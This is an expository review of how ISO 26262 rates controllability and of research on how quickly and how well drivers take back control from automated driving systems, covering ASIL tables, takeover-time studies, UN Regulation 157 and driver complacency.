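# The controllability parameter and human takeover assumptions in automated driving

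## How ISO 26262 rates a driver's ability to prevent harm

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2011 and issued a second edition in 2018. Carmakers and their suppliers use it to decide how carefully they must build electronics such as a brake controller or the computer that keeps a car in its lane. Part 3 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. It leaves out nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing has broken.

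Part 3 of ISO 26262 sets out the hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list the ways a function could go wrong (such as steering too far or switching itself off), consider each malfunction in a range of driving situations, and rate every resulting hazardous event on three scales. Severity is how serious the injuries would be. Exposure is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction is dangerous. Controllability is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm by reacting in time. The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Below A, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

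The safety requirements for the electronics are therefore lower when the driver can prevent harm after a failure. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) describes this as taking credit for the driver, and traces the idea in car safety to the European DRIVE projects of the early 1990s. Engineers on those projects sorted failures into five classes, from nuisance to uncontrollable. A later project, CAST, used vehicle simulation to check the assumption that less controllable failures lead to more accidents.

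### The ASIL table

Each scale starts at zero, and a hazard with a zero on any of them needs no ASIL. Severity then runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) through S2 (severe injuries that people will probably survive) to S3 (injuries that may well be fatal). Exposure runs from E1, a very low probability, to E4, which covers situations that make up more than a tenth of operating time. C1 means "simply controllable", C2 "normally controllable" and C3 "difficult to control or uncontrollable". Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, reproduce the table that combines them:

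| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Each rating in the table follows from the sum of the three class numbers: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. For a fault that could kill (S3) in a situation that cars are in all the time (E4), the function needs ASIL D at C3, ASIL C at C2, and ASIL B at C1. The electronics and the crash are the same in all three cases, so the rating changes only with the estimate of the driver's ability to prevent harm.

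A higher ASIL means more work for the manufacturer, because the ASIL determines how strongly the standard recommends each method for developing the system, its hardware and its software. For hardware, ASIL D also brings a target of less than one dangerous failure in 100 million operating hours. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to assume that drivers can prevent harm, since that assumption can lower the ASIL. Ellims and Monkhouse, writing in *Agonising over ASILs* as developers of in-wheel electric motors, found that designers can influence little in the assessment other than controllability. The physics of the crash determines severity, and exposure is mostly determined by counting how often a driving situation occurs.

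Ellims and Monkhouse warn that exposure still leaves room for "salami slicing", in which an engineer describes a situation so narrowly, such as a motorway with a cyclist on it, that it becomes rare enough to lower the ASIL. The standard requires the worst ASIL found across all situations, but this doesn't help much if the engineer has described every situation that narrowly.

### Which people, and which driver

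Becker and colleagues quote the 2011 edition's definition of controllability as the ability to prevent a particular harm through "the timely reactions of the persons involved", who may be helped by external measures. They add in a footnote that these people can include the driver, the passengers and anyone near the outside of the vehicle, so a pedestrian who has time to step back or another motorist who brakes would also count.

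Paraphrases of the standard's definition of controllability often mention only the driver, although the standard includes other people. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) defines it as avoiding harm through the reactions "of the driver", and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) refers to the ability of an average driver. This makes little difference for most hazards in an ordinary car. But if nobody is at the wheel, the driver-only definition rules out controllability, while the standard's own wording does not entirely rule it out.

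Engineers assume an average driver who is fit to drive and has had standard driver training, which excludes drunk, drowsy and unlicensed drivers. Monkhouse identifies two further assumptions that engineers seldom write down. The first, which comes from the Vienna Convention, the international treaty on road traffic rules, is that drivers are always in control of their vehicle and responsible for it. The second is that drivers know what is happening around the car because they are driving it. These assumptions are harmless when a person does all the driving but become doubtful once the car does part of it.

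Annex B of Part 3 defines the classes by percentage. C1 means that about 99% of people can avoid the harm, C2 means 90% or more, and C3 means fewer than 90%. The annex is informative, so these figures are not binding. In Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, Chris Hobbs and Patrick Lee point out that the wording is imprecise. In the 2011 edition, C2 applies when 90% or more of drivers or other traffic participants are "usually able to avoid harm", but the entry doesn't specify which drivers make up the 90% or how often "usually" is. C3 also has no lower limit, so a fault that 85% of drivers could handle gets the same rating as one that nobody could.

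Monkhouse reports that, in practice, the rating often depends on the judgment of experts who know the function and how cars handle. Monkhouse considers this defensible for an industry whose products have changed slowly and kept much the same controls for a century.

Engineers can sometimes do better by working backwards from what drivers can handle to how bad a failure they may allow. A fault in one in-wheel motor pulls the car to one side, much as a gust of wind does, and earlier studies of gusts and steering errors had shown that drivers correct such a pull by reflex. Ellims and Monkhouse injected motor faults into a test vehicle and estimated reaction times for 89 runs. The times were under half a second, broadly consistent with a reflex. In one trace, the steering correction began about 0.2 seconds after the fault and finished at about 0.5 seconds. A designer can then limit the torque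 error so that the car never turns faster than drivers can correct. Monkhouse gives a similar limit for engine control: acceleration may not exceed the driver's demand by more than 1.5 meters per second squared for longer than a second.

This works because drivers already have the right response. Ellims and Monkhouse are much less confident about failures that require thought, where the driver may take a second or more to do anything useful.

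### What a test with 20 drivers can show

An engineer who wants evidence for C2 can put ordinary people in a car, trigger the fault without warning, and count how many react in time to avoid a crash. The European research project PReVENT published a Code of Practice for driver assistance systems in 2009. Under that code, 20 valid trials with naive subjects are enough for C2 if all of them are successful.

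If a proportion p of all drivers can control the fault, the chance that n randomly chosen drivers all succeed is pⁿ. When all n drivers in a test succeed, the engineer can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p for which pⁿ is below 5%. The lowest value that can't be rejected is the one for which pⁿ = 0.05, which is 0.861 when n = 20. So 20 successes out of 20 support a success rate of at least 86%, slightly short of the 90% that C2 requires. The Code of Practice gives the figure as 85% and treats it as sufficient.

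Turned around, the formula gives the number of drivers for a chosen rate:

n = log(0.05) / log(p)

Showing that 90% of drivers can cope requires 29 drivers (28.4 rounded up), and showing 99% requires 299 (298.1 rounded up). Every driver in these tests must succeed. If one fails, the number needed to show 90% rises from 29 to 46.

Such tests are also hard to pass. Even if exactly 99% of drivers can handle a fault, there is only a 75% chance that all 29 drivers in a test will do so, and a 5% chance that all 299 will in the larger test. The Code of Practice therefore treats statistical proof of C1 as too much effort. Engineers commonly rely on expert judgment to separate C1 from C2, so the class that brings the largest reduction is the one they are least likely to have tested.

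The calculation also applies only to drivers like those in the test, in the condition they were in, however large the sample. Twenty people driving an unfamiliar car for an experiment are probably paying attention to it, so their results may not hold for inattentive drivers.

### The same fault with different drivers

Whether drivers are paying attention depends partly on how much the car does for them. SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under set conditions, and the driver may stop watching but must take over when the car signals them to. A Level 4 car needs no human help under its conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none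 anywhere.

Becker and colleagues analyzed automated lane centering, which steers continuously to hold a car in its lane, at every automation level from 1 to 5. They worked at the Volpe Center, a US government transportation research center, for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They identified five hazards and rated them across 48 driving situations defined by speed, road type, maneuver and the presence of pedestrians.

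At Level 2, they were unsure which driver to rate. The official assumption is that the driver is watching and can steer at once if the function cuts out. But the press had reported drivers misusing such systems, and reaction times in research (covered in the next section) ranged from 0.7 seconds for a first steering response to around 10 seconds for attention to return to the road. They therefore separated Level 2 systems whose design ensures that the driver stays engaged from those where foreseeable misuse can leave the driver unable to respond immediately because the design does not ensure this.

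| Hazard | Level 1 | Level 2, driver engaged | Level 2, driver not engaged | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little steering | B | B | D | D |
| Too much steering | D | D | D | D |
| Unexpected loss of lane centering | B | B | D | D |
| Improper transition between driver and system | B | B | D | D (at Levels 4 and 5, only if a person can take over) |
| Lane centering impedes other vehicle systems | B | B | D | D |

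In one of the cases Becker and colleagues rated, a car is traveling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, the system steers too little, the driver is not engaged, and the car hits a rigid object off the road. They rated this S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. If the driver were attentive and severity and exposure stayed the same, ASIL B would be possible only at C1. In the terms of Annex B, about 99% of drivers would have to be able to prevent the harm. Demonstrating this takes 299 trials in which every driver succeeds, but Becker and colleagues were working by analysis at the concept stage.

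A failure that causes too much steering is rated ASIL D even at Level 1, so having an attentive driver does not lower the rating. This is probably because a hard turn of the wheel at speed can carry a car out of its lane before a driver whose hands are already on the wheel can correct it. In-wheel motors had a comparable problem, but their designers could get a lower rating by limiting the failure to a size that an attentive driver could correct.

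Becker and colleagues also found a problem with one obvious remedy, which is to have lane centering switch itself off when it detects an inattentive driver. If the driver does not respond, neither the driver nor the system is steering. In their test scenario for this case, the system is expected to keep control until the driver is engaged again.

The Level 3 column is perhaps the most awkward. A Level 3 car relies on a person as its fallback, to bring it to safety when the automation reaches its limits. Yet Becker and colleagues rated controllability at C3 for Level 3, because the driver might not be engaged enough to intervene promptly and an alert might not come early enough.

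### When nobody is driving

Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 for Levels 4 and 5. Some designs have no steering wheel or pedals, so the occupants could not intervene. No rule required manufacturers to fit another system that would step in when lane centering failed, so the researchers did not assume one. They chose C3 as the most conservative value. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* also assigns C3 from Level 3 upward, but because the person in the car may be blind or disabled, or may never have learned to drive.

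C3 leads to ASIL D only in combination with S3 and E4, so Hobbs and Lee go too far when they conclude in Electronic Design that without a human driver every safety-related component would need ASIL D. They also concede in a note that passengers and people outside the car still count toward controllability.

Shinde and colleagues propose applying the same rating logic to a car's own backup system instead of the driver. Their "transferability" is the probability that the backup brings the car to a safe state in time, with classes T0 to T3 modeled on C0 to C3. They base the class on the lower end of the confidence interval, the same cautious method by which 20 successes out of 20 count as 86%. They also compare what the backup should achieve by design with what it can achieve on a particular road, where the shoulder may be blocked. Their proposal to the standards bodies is not yet in force.

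A less visible problem lies in the rest of the car. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, consider what happens when a company adds a self-driving system to an existing vehicle. The engineers who rated that vehicle's brakes, lights and powertrain took credit for a competent human, and those ratings stay in the file after the human has gone. Koopman and his co-authors list things that such a human does:

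- pressing the brake pedal much harder when power assistance fails
- pumping the brakes by hand when the anti-lock system gives up on a slippery road
- bringing the car to a stop by ambient light after the headlights go out at speed

If the new system cannot do the same, the safety case has a gap. The company may not know where the gap is, since it may have no access to the original analysis. Koopman, Kane and Black recommend doing a new analysis of the vehicle's components and treating any defect that has already occurred in comparable production cars as a credible failure. Monkhouse sees a milder version of this problem at lower levels of automation. Lane keeping assistance intervenes when a driver has drifted and has probably lost track of the road, so an old rating for the loss of power steering may no longer be valid.

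### Faults, performance limits and misuse

ISO 26262 covers hardware and software faults, but a car can also be dangerous when everything works as designed. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that fails to recognize a pedestrian in unusual lighting because its developers had not expected that situation. A companion standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers such gaps in a system's specification, as well as limits in its performance.

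ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver not paying attention at Level 2, but not deliberate abuse. Van der Ploeg and colleagues explain two forms of misuse. Direct misuse can trigger the hazard itself, as when a driver switches on a highway function in a city. Indirect misuse, such as inattention, does not trigger a hazard but leaves the driver less able to control one. In ISO's worked example, harm occurs only if the car steers along a wrong path while the driver is not watching and the camera that should detect the inattention fails to do so.

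The boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is not sharp. ISO lists foreseeable misuse under both, and Monkhouse reports that some engineers read "malfunctioning behaviour" in ISO 26262 as any unintended behavior, while many others take it to mean only faults. Becker and colleagues included misuse in an ISO 26262 rating, which seems sounder, because a driver looking at a phone is no better at catching a broken sensor than at catching a working sensor's mistake. If a manufacturer records inattention in its ISO 21448 analysis but rates controllability under ISO 26262 for an attentive driver, the rating assumes a level of attention that the manufacturer's own analysis gives reason to doubt.

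The 2018 edition of Part 3 remains the published text. ISO has listed it for revision, at a stage that began in July 2024.

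## How quickly and how well drivers take back control

Becker and colleagues gave Level 3 cars the worst controllability class because a driver who has stopped watching the road may not be ready to take over in time. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments, most of them since 2015, to measure how long such drivers need.

### From the request to stable driving

Suppose a Level 3 car is traveling at 120 km/h on a motorway while the driver reads. Two crashed vehicles block the lane about 230 meters ahead, and the car issues a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume driving. At that speed, the car will reach the obstacle in seven seconds, an interval called the time budget.

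The driver has to notice the signal, look up at the road, and move their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals, perhaps after putting something down. Meanwhile, the driver must work out what is wrong and choose between braking and steering. The driver then has to act, finish the maneuver, and settle the car into steady driving. Some drivers lose more time because they are unsure which mode the car is in, which van der Ploeg and colleagues call mode confusion.

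Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, defined as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed past 10% of its travel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) uses this definition in a review of 100 articles. Other researchers measure up to the moment the hands return to the wheel, so published times are not always comparable.

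Takeover time covers only the first part of a takeover, while takeover quality covers the rest, such as how hard the driver brakes or swerves and how close the car comes to hitting something. Drivers can take over quickly but badly. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites several experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

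### What 129 experiments found

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, who had to take over from automation at Level 2 or higher after a request or a critical event on the road. The experiments gave 520 mean takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaging 2.72. The range is wide partly because the tasks differed so much. In one experiment, participants took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake for a bright red stop sign. The participants who averaged almost 20 seconds were responding to a 60-second countdown.

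To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, where little else differed:

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
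| Any takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer experiments each. Zhang and colleagues also looked at correlations across all the experiments and fitted a statistical model that held the other conditions constant. The main effects remained, though some changed in size. In the model's baseline case, an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request and a visual task, the mean takeover time was 2.15 seconds. It rose to 2.71 seconds when the driver was holding a device and to 3.43 seconds when urgency was low. Age had no consistent effect.

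Drivers with more time take longer to take back control because they check the mirrors and adjust their seating position first. An engineer therefore can't treat takeover time as a fixed property of the driver and subtract it from the time budget, since changing the budget also changes the takeover time.

If drivers take over a second faster the second time, only their first trial in a controllability test shows how they respond when surprised, so a test that needs 299 successes needs 299 different people. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis (92 of 129) tested the same participants under more than one condition, so their averages probably underestimate how long drivers take to respond to their first takeover request.

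### How much time is enough

Liang and colleagues found no agreement on how much time drivers need to take back control. The recommended time budgets in the experiments they tabulate range from 5 to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is a common choice for distracted drivers, but some researchers who tested it found that drivers still understood the situation poorly. With a much longer budget, a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may mistake the takeover request for a false alarm.

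They suggest letting the car adapt the time budget by predicting the driver's takeover time and adding a buffer for the maneuver. From the published recommendations, they calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. Takeover time ends at the driver's first input, so it leaves out most of the recommended time budget.

Evidence from ordinary roads supports the need for such a buffer. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems and reviewed 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the system was still on, typically less than a tenth of a second before it switched off.

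Many of these drivers were still getting closer to the car in front when they took over. Wang and Zhou tracked the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. In 78.5% of 2,031 such cases, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. They estimate that about a quarter of these conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

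The time to collision can keep falling even when a driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. If a car is 40 meters behind another and closing at 10 meters per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds. Braking at just over 1.25 meters per second squared is enough to avoid a crash if the car in front keeps its speed, but the time to collision won't rise at first unless the braking exceeds 2.5 meters per second squared. The recordings do establish that danger often continues after the driver has responded. They can't be used to determine takeover times for Level 3, because these drivers were supposed to be watching the road and mostly had no request to respond to.

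### Why an average cannot settle the class

A controllability class depends on the share of drivers who avoid harm, about 99% for C1 and at least 90% for C2. The slowest drivers determine that share, and the average takeover time is a poor guide to theirs because the distribution has a long tail, with some drivers taking far longer than the mean.

This example assumes that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for such data, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. These values are close to some that Liang and colleagues list, such as a mean of 3.61 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.79 for young drivers who had been reading. The last column adds 4 seconds for the maneuver, the shortest buffer that kept collisions to an acceptable rate in one of the experiments they review.

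| Share of drivers | Have responded by | With 4 seconds to avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 s | 6.7 s |
| 90% | 4.9 s | 8.9 s |
| 99% | 8.1 s | 12.1 s |

On these assumptions, a car would have to give about 9 seconds' notice to justify C2 and about 12 to justify C1, although the average driver responds in 3. Even these figures assume that everyone who responds with 4 seconds left avoids the harm. With less notice, real drivers would probably respond somewhat faster but less well.

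The published means also omit the worst cases, in which a participant did not respond at all. If 2% of drivers are asleep, no time budget is long enough to bring a fault to C1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accidents may come from such extremes, and advise against using their results to decide what time budget is safe.

Nearly all of these experiments used a simulator, which adds another uncertainty, and only 5 of the 129 took place in a real car. Participants in a simulator know that they can't be hurt, which may make them slower. Liang and colleagues compared the 2.72-second average with an average of 1.14 seconds, which they calculated from 1,143 takeovers in real cars reported by four manufacturers. But people driving for a manufacturer are likely to be trained testers who expect trouble, so the difference may have little to do with the simulator. Zhang and colleagues trust the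 direction of the effects more than the exact times, which seems right. The direction is enough to show that holding a phone makes takeovers worse, but assigning a controllability class requires the exact times.

Researchers in Munich have proposed deriving a controllability factor for hands-off driving from takeover-time studies and models of how drivers behave. They argue that ISO 26262 offers no plausible way to rate a driver who is neither holding the wheel nor supervising. Measured times would improve on expert guesses, but takeover studies mostly concern situations in which the car can give notice, while many of the malfunctions that ISO 26262 covers take effect at once. In the tests by Ellims and Monkhouse, drivers corrected a sudden pull to one side within about half a second, but their hands were already on the wheel. A driver holding a tablet may need longer than that just to reach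 the wheel. For sudden steering faults at Level 3, takeover data would mostly confirm the C3 rating that Becker and colleagues chose by analysis.

### What the car does if nobody responds

Regulators require the car to stop itself if the driver does not respond. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval rules for automated lane keeping systems, which do all the driving within a lane on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. It took effect in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record, and at first limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself while coming to a safe stop.

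The regulation's term for a takeover request is a transition demand. It begins with a visual signal plus sound or vibration, and the car turns off any film or game on its built-in screens. Within 4 seconds, the warning must escalate and include a vibration or jolt. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car starts a minimum risk maneuver at least 10 seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 meters per second squared.

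A car holding 130 km/h covers about 360 meters in those 10 seconds, then about 160 more while braking. For something known in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. For something unexpected, such as roadworks, the system issues the demand as soon as the car detects the problem. The system keeps driving throughout. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle without help, and to brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent.

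This makes the 10 seconds quite different from the time budget in an experiment. In the illustration above, 99.7% of drivers would have responded within 10 seconds. The rest would be in a car that is slowing down, whereas in an experiment they would have hit the obstacle. In most situations, the regulation doesn't rely on a person to prevent the crash, though it still relies on one to resume the journey.

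The car must also check that a driver is available. It issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, every 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. These checks should catch many of the sleeping drivers whom the experiments leave out. They probably won't catch a driver absorbed in a phone, because that driver still blinks normally.

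Severe failures, such as a failed control unit or a loss of electrical power, are the weak point. The minimum risk maneuver may then start immediately, and the regulation allows for the possibility that the system no longer meets its requirements. The system must only "aim at enabling a safe transition of control back to the driver". ISO 26262 covers such faults, and when they occur, the safety argument may again depend on a driver who was not watching.

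Newer rules may replace some of this. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under a broader UN regulation on automated driving.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Few drivers will face a transition demand soon, because the main sellers of Level 3 cars have pulled back from the technology. In early 2026, heise online's *Autonomous Driving* listed the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS as the only cars that offered Level 3. Mercedes had by then backed away from it with the revised S-Class, and electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that BMW would drop it from the 7 Series in late April. BMW had charged €6,000 for a system that worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. In March, its research chief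 said demand was not yet strong enough to make Level 3 profitable (S&P Global, 2026).

Among other companies, General Motors still plans to introduce an "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and later extend it to other models (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen is testing Level 3 on public roads in the Chinese city of Hefei and hopes to deliver cars in 2027, though its permit doesn't allow sales (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

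Mercedes has moved to a more capable form of driver assistance, which King (2026) calls "Level 2++" in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*. The SAE scheme does not define the plus signs, and the driver must watch the road as with any other Level 2 system. The safety argument therefore relies more on the driver than it does at Level 3, because a Level 3 driver gets a warning and at least 10 seconds before the car begins to stop, while a Level 2 driver may have to notice the problem unaided.

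### Rating the car's own fallback

At Level 4 the car must act as its own fallback. It has to reach a safe state in time without creating a new danger on the way. The transferability rating of Shinde and colleagues is meant for this situation. Three of the six authors work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving subsidiary of the truckmaker Daimler Truck.

The best class, T0, is for a fallback that takes over with no interruption. T1 is for one that works reliably but with reduced performance. T2 is for one that works only under some conditions, and perhaps can only stop the car in its lane. T3 means no usable fallback exists. An engineer who claims a class has to specify the type of fault, the road conditions and the time available, and report how quickly the car detected the fault, how quickly it reacted, where it stopped and how often it succeeded.

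Shinde and colleagues put a number on the gap between design and evidence:

gap = achievable class − designed class

Suppose a company claims T0 for the design of a truck's backup system, but the evidence supports only T2 on a stretch of road with a blocked shoulder. The gap is 2, so under the proposal the claim is invalid there unless the company changes the design or keeps the truck off such roads. If the gap is 1, the company must qualify the claim, test further or restrict where the vehicle operates. If the gap is 0 or below, the evidence supports the claim.

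An engineer who assumes an attentive driver and writes C1 is also making a design claim, but controllability has no such check to compare the rating with how drivers behave on the road. A backup system is also easier to test, since engineers can inject the same fault 299 times, whereas a driver could learn to expect it. But Shinde and colleagues leave the pass marks for each class to be set separately for each type of vehicle and road. Until they are set, one company may rate a system T1 while another rates the same system T2.

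Driverless cars have a growing safety record. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. They read the companies' crash reports to judge which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

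This is good evidence that a car can be safer than human drivers with nobody ready to take over, at least for the cars and places studied. But it measures crash rates, which don't show how good the fallback is. In a hypothetical example, a main system that fails once in a million miles with a fallback that works half the time causes as many crashes as one that fails ten times as often with a fallback that works 95% of the time, yet their T classes would be very different.

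## Whether drivers stay attentive while automation drives

A driver using a Level 2 system has to notice the car's errors and correct them at once, although there is almost always nothing to correct. Often the car issues no takeover request, because it cannot warn about an object that its sensors have missed. The Level 2 ratings by Becker and colleagues depended heavily on whether the driver was engaged, so it matters how well drivers notice and correct errors.

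### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the difficulty decades before carmakers sold Level 2 systems. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the automation and take over when it failed. One irony is that designers who thought people unreliable left them the tasks that were too hard to automate.

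Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is even harder, because manual skills fade without practice and an operator who has not been controlling the plant knows little about its current state. Operators also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training, because it gives operators the least practice.

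Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Many Level 2 failures develop that quickly. But drivers have an advantage over plant operators, because most have years of practice at steering and braking and still do both often.

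### Complacency and competing tasks

In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave people three tasks on a simple flight simulator: keep a marker on target with a joystick, manage the fuel, and watch an automated system that was supposed to detect and fix engine faults. The system missed some faults, and the participants had to catch them. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, while for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Participants caught about 82% of the missed faults when reliability varied and about 33% when it was constant. When watching the engine system was their only task, they caught nearly all of them.

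Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this and later work and found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. They see complacency as largely a matter of how people divide their attention, and consider it fairly sensible to look less often at something that rarely fails.

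This is more hopeful than Bainbridge's view, since it suggests that a driver with nothing else to do might monitor well enough. But a system that takes over steering and speed also makes it easier to pick up a phone, which gives the driver a competing task again. Designers also can't copy the varying reliability that kept people alert in the experiment. Bainbridge had already rejected adding artificial failures because operators would stop trusting the system.

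A more reliable system can therefore have a weaker human safeguard. The rate of harm is the rate at which the automation fails multiplied by the share of failures that the driver misses:

harm rate = failure rate × share missed

An engineer who tests controllability on an early, unreliable prototype may overestimate how well drivers will supervise the finished product, because drivers may relax as the automation improves. Suppose the prototype needs a correction every 1,000 km and its drivers miss 1% of them, which gives one crash per 100,000 km. The finished product needs a correction every 10,000 km, but its drivers have relaxed and miss 20%, which gives one crash per 50,000 km. The crash rate has doubled even though the automation is ten times as reliable. These numbers are invented, and real drivers may not become that much worse.

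### Crashing with eyes on the road

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a system that almost never failed. The researchers were all from Volvo Cars. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyzes two of the experiments, with 76 drivers, in more detail.

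The car seemed to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat controlled it. The researchers told participants that the system had limits and might not handle objects in the lane, and 60 of the 76 had classroom training. A warning appeared if a driver looked away too often or too long. Participants followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. That car then suddenly left the lane, revealing a stationary object about 60 meters, or three seconds, ahead. The object was either a garbage bag or a balloon made to look like a car. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

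Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

Holding the wheel made no clear difference. Of the 30 drivers required to hold it, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. Trust mattered much more. Of the 46 drivers who afterwards reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 26 who reported low trust. Both groups glimpsed the object as they came over a crest, and first showed surprise more than seven seconds before reaching it. But the typical low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before.

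Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act, even though the researchers had told them it might not. They were answering after the crash, which may have influenced what they said, and Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. Attention also played some part, as about 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour.

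Of these drivers, 72% avoided the harm, well below the 90% that ISO 26262 requires for a C2 rating. The drivers were sober and had just learned about the system's limits, and warnings kept their eyes on the road.

### Correcting a sudden drift with hands off

Researchers at BMW got a much better result on public highways in Phoenix, Arizona. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues had 20 people drive hands-free at about 65 to 70 mph. A safety driver in the passenger seat made the car drift toward the shoulder twice, first with an urgent warning and later without a warning.

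Every driver controlled both drifts. In the 18 available videos (two were missing), reaction times ranged from 0.42 to 1.44 seconds, measured from the start of the sideways movement. Drivers reacted faster with the warning. The drift without a warning always came second, after drivers had already experienced one drift, so the benefit of a warning may be larger than the study suggests.

Under the PReVENT Code of Practice, 20 successes out of 20 would be enough for C2, but this result needs more caution because the safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was attentive and no other vehicle was close. Several cars also crossed the lane marking with one wheel, and the safety driver helped stabilize some of them, partly because the participant had steered too hard. The result supports good controllability for attentive drivers with some room beside them.

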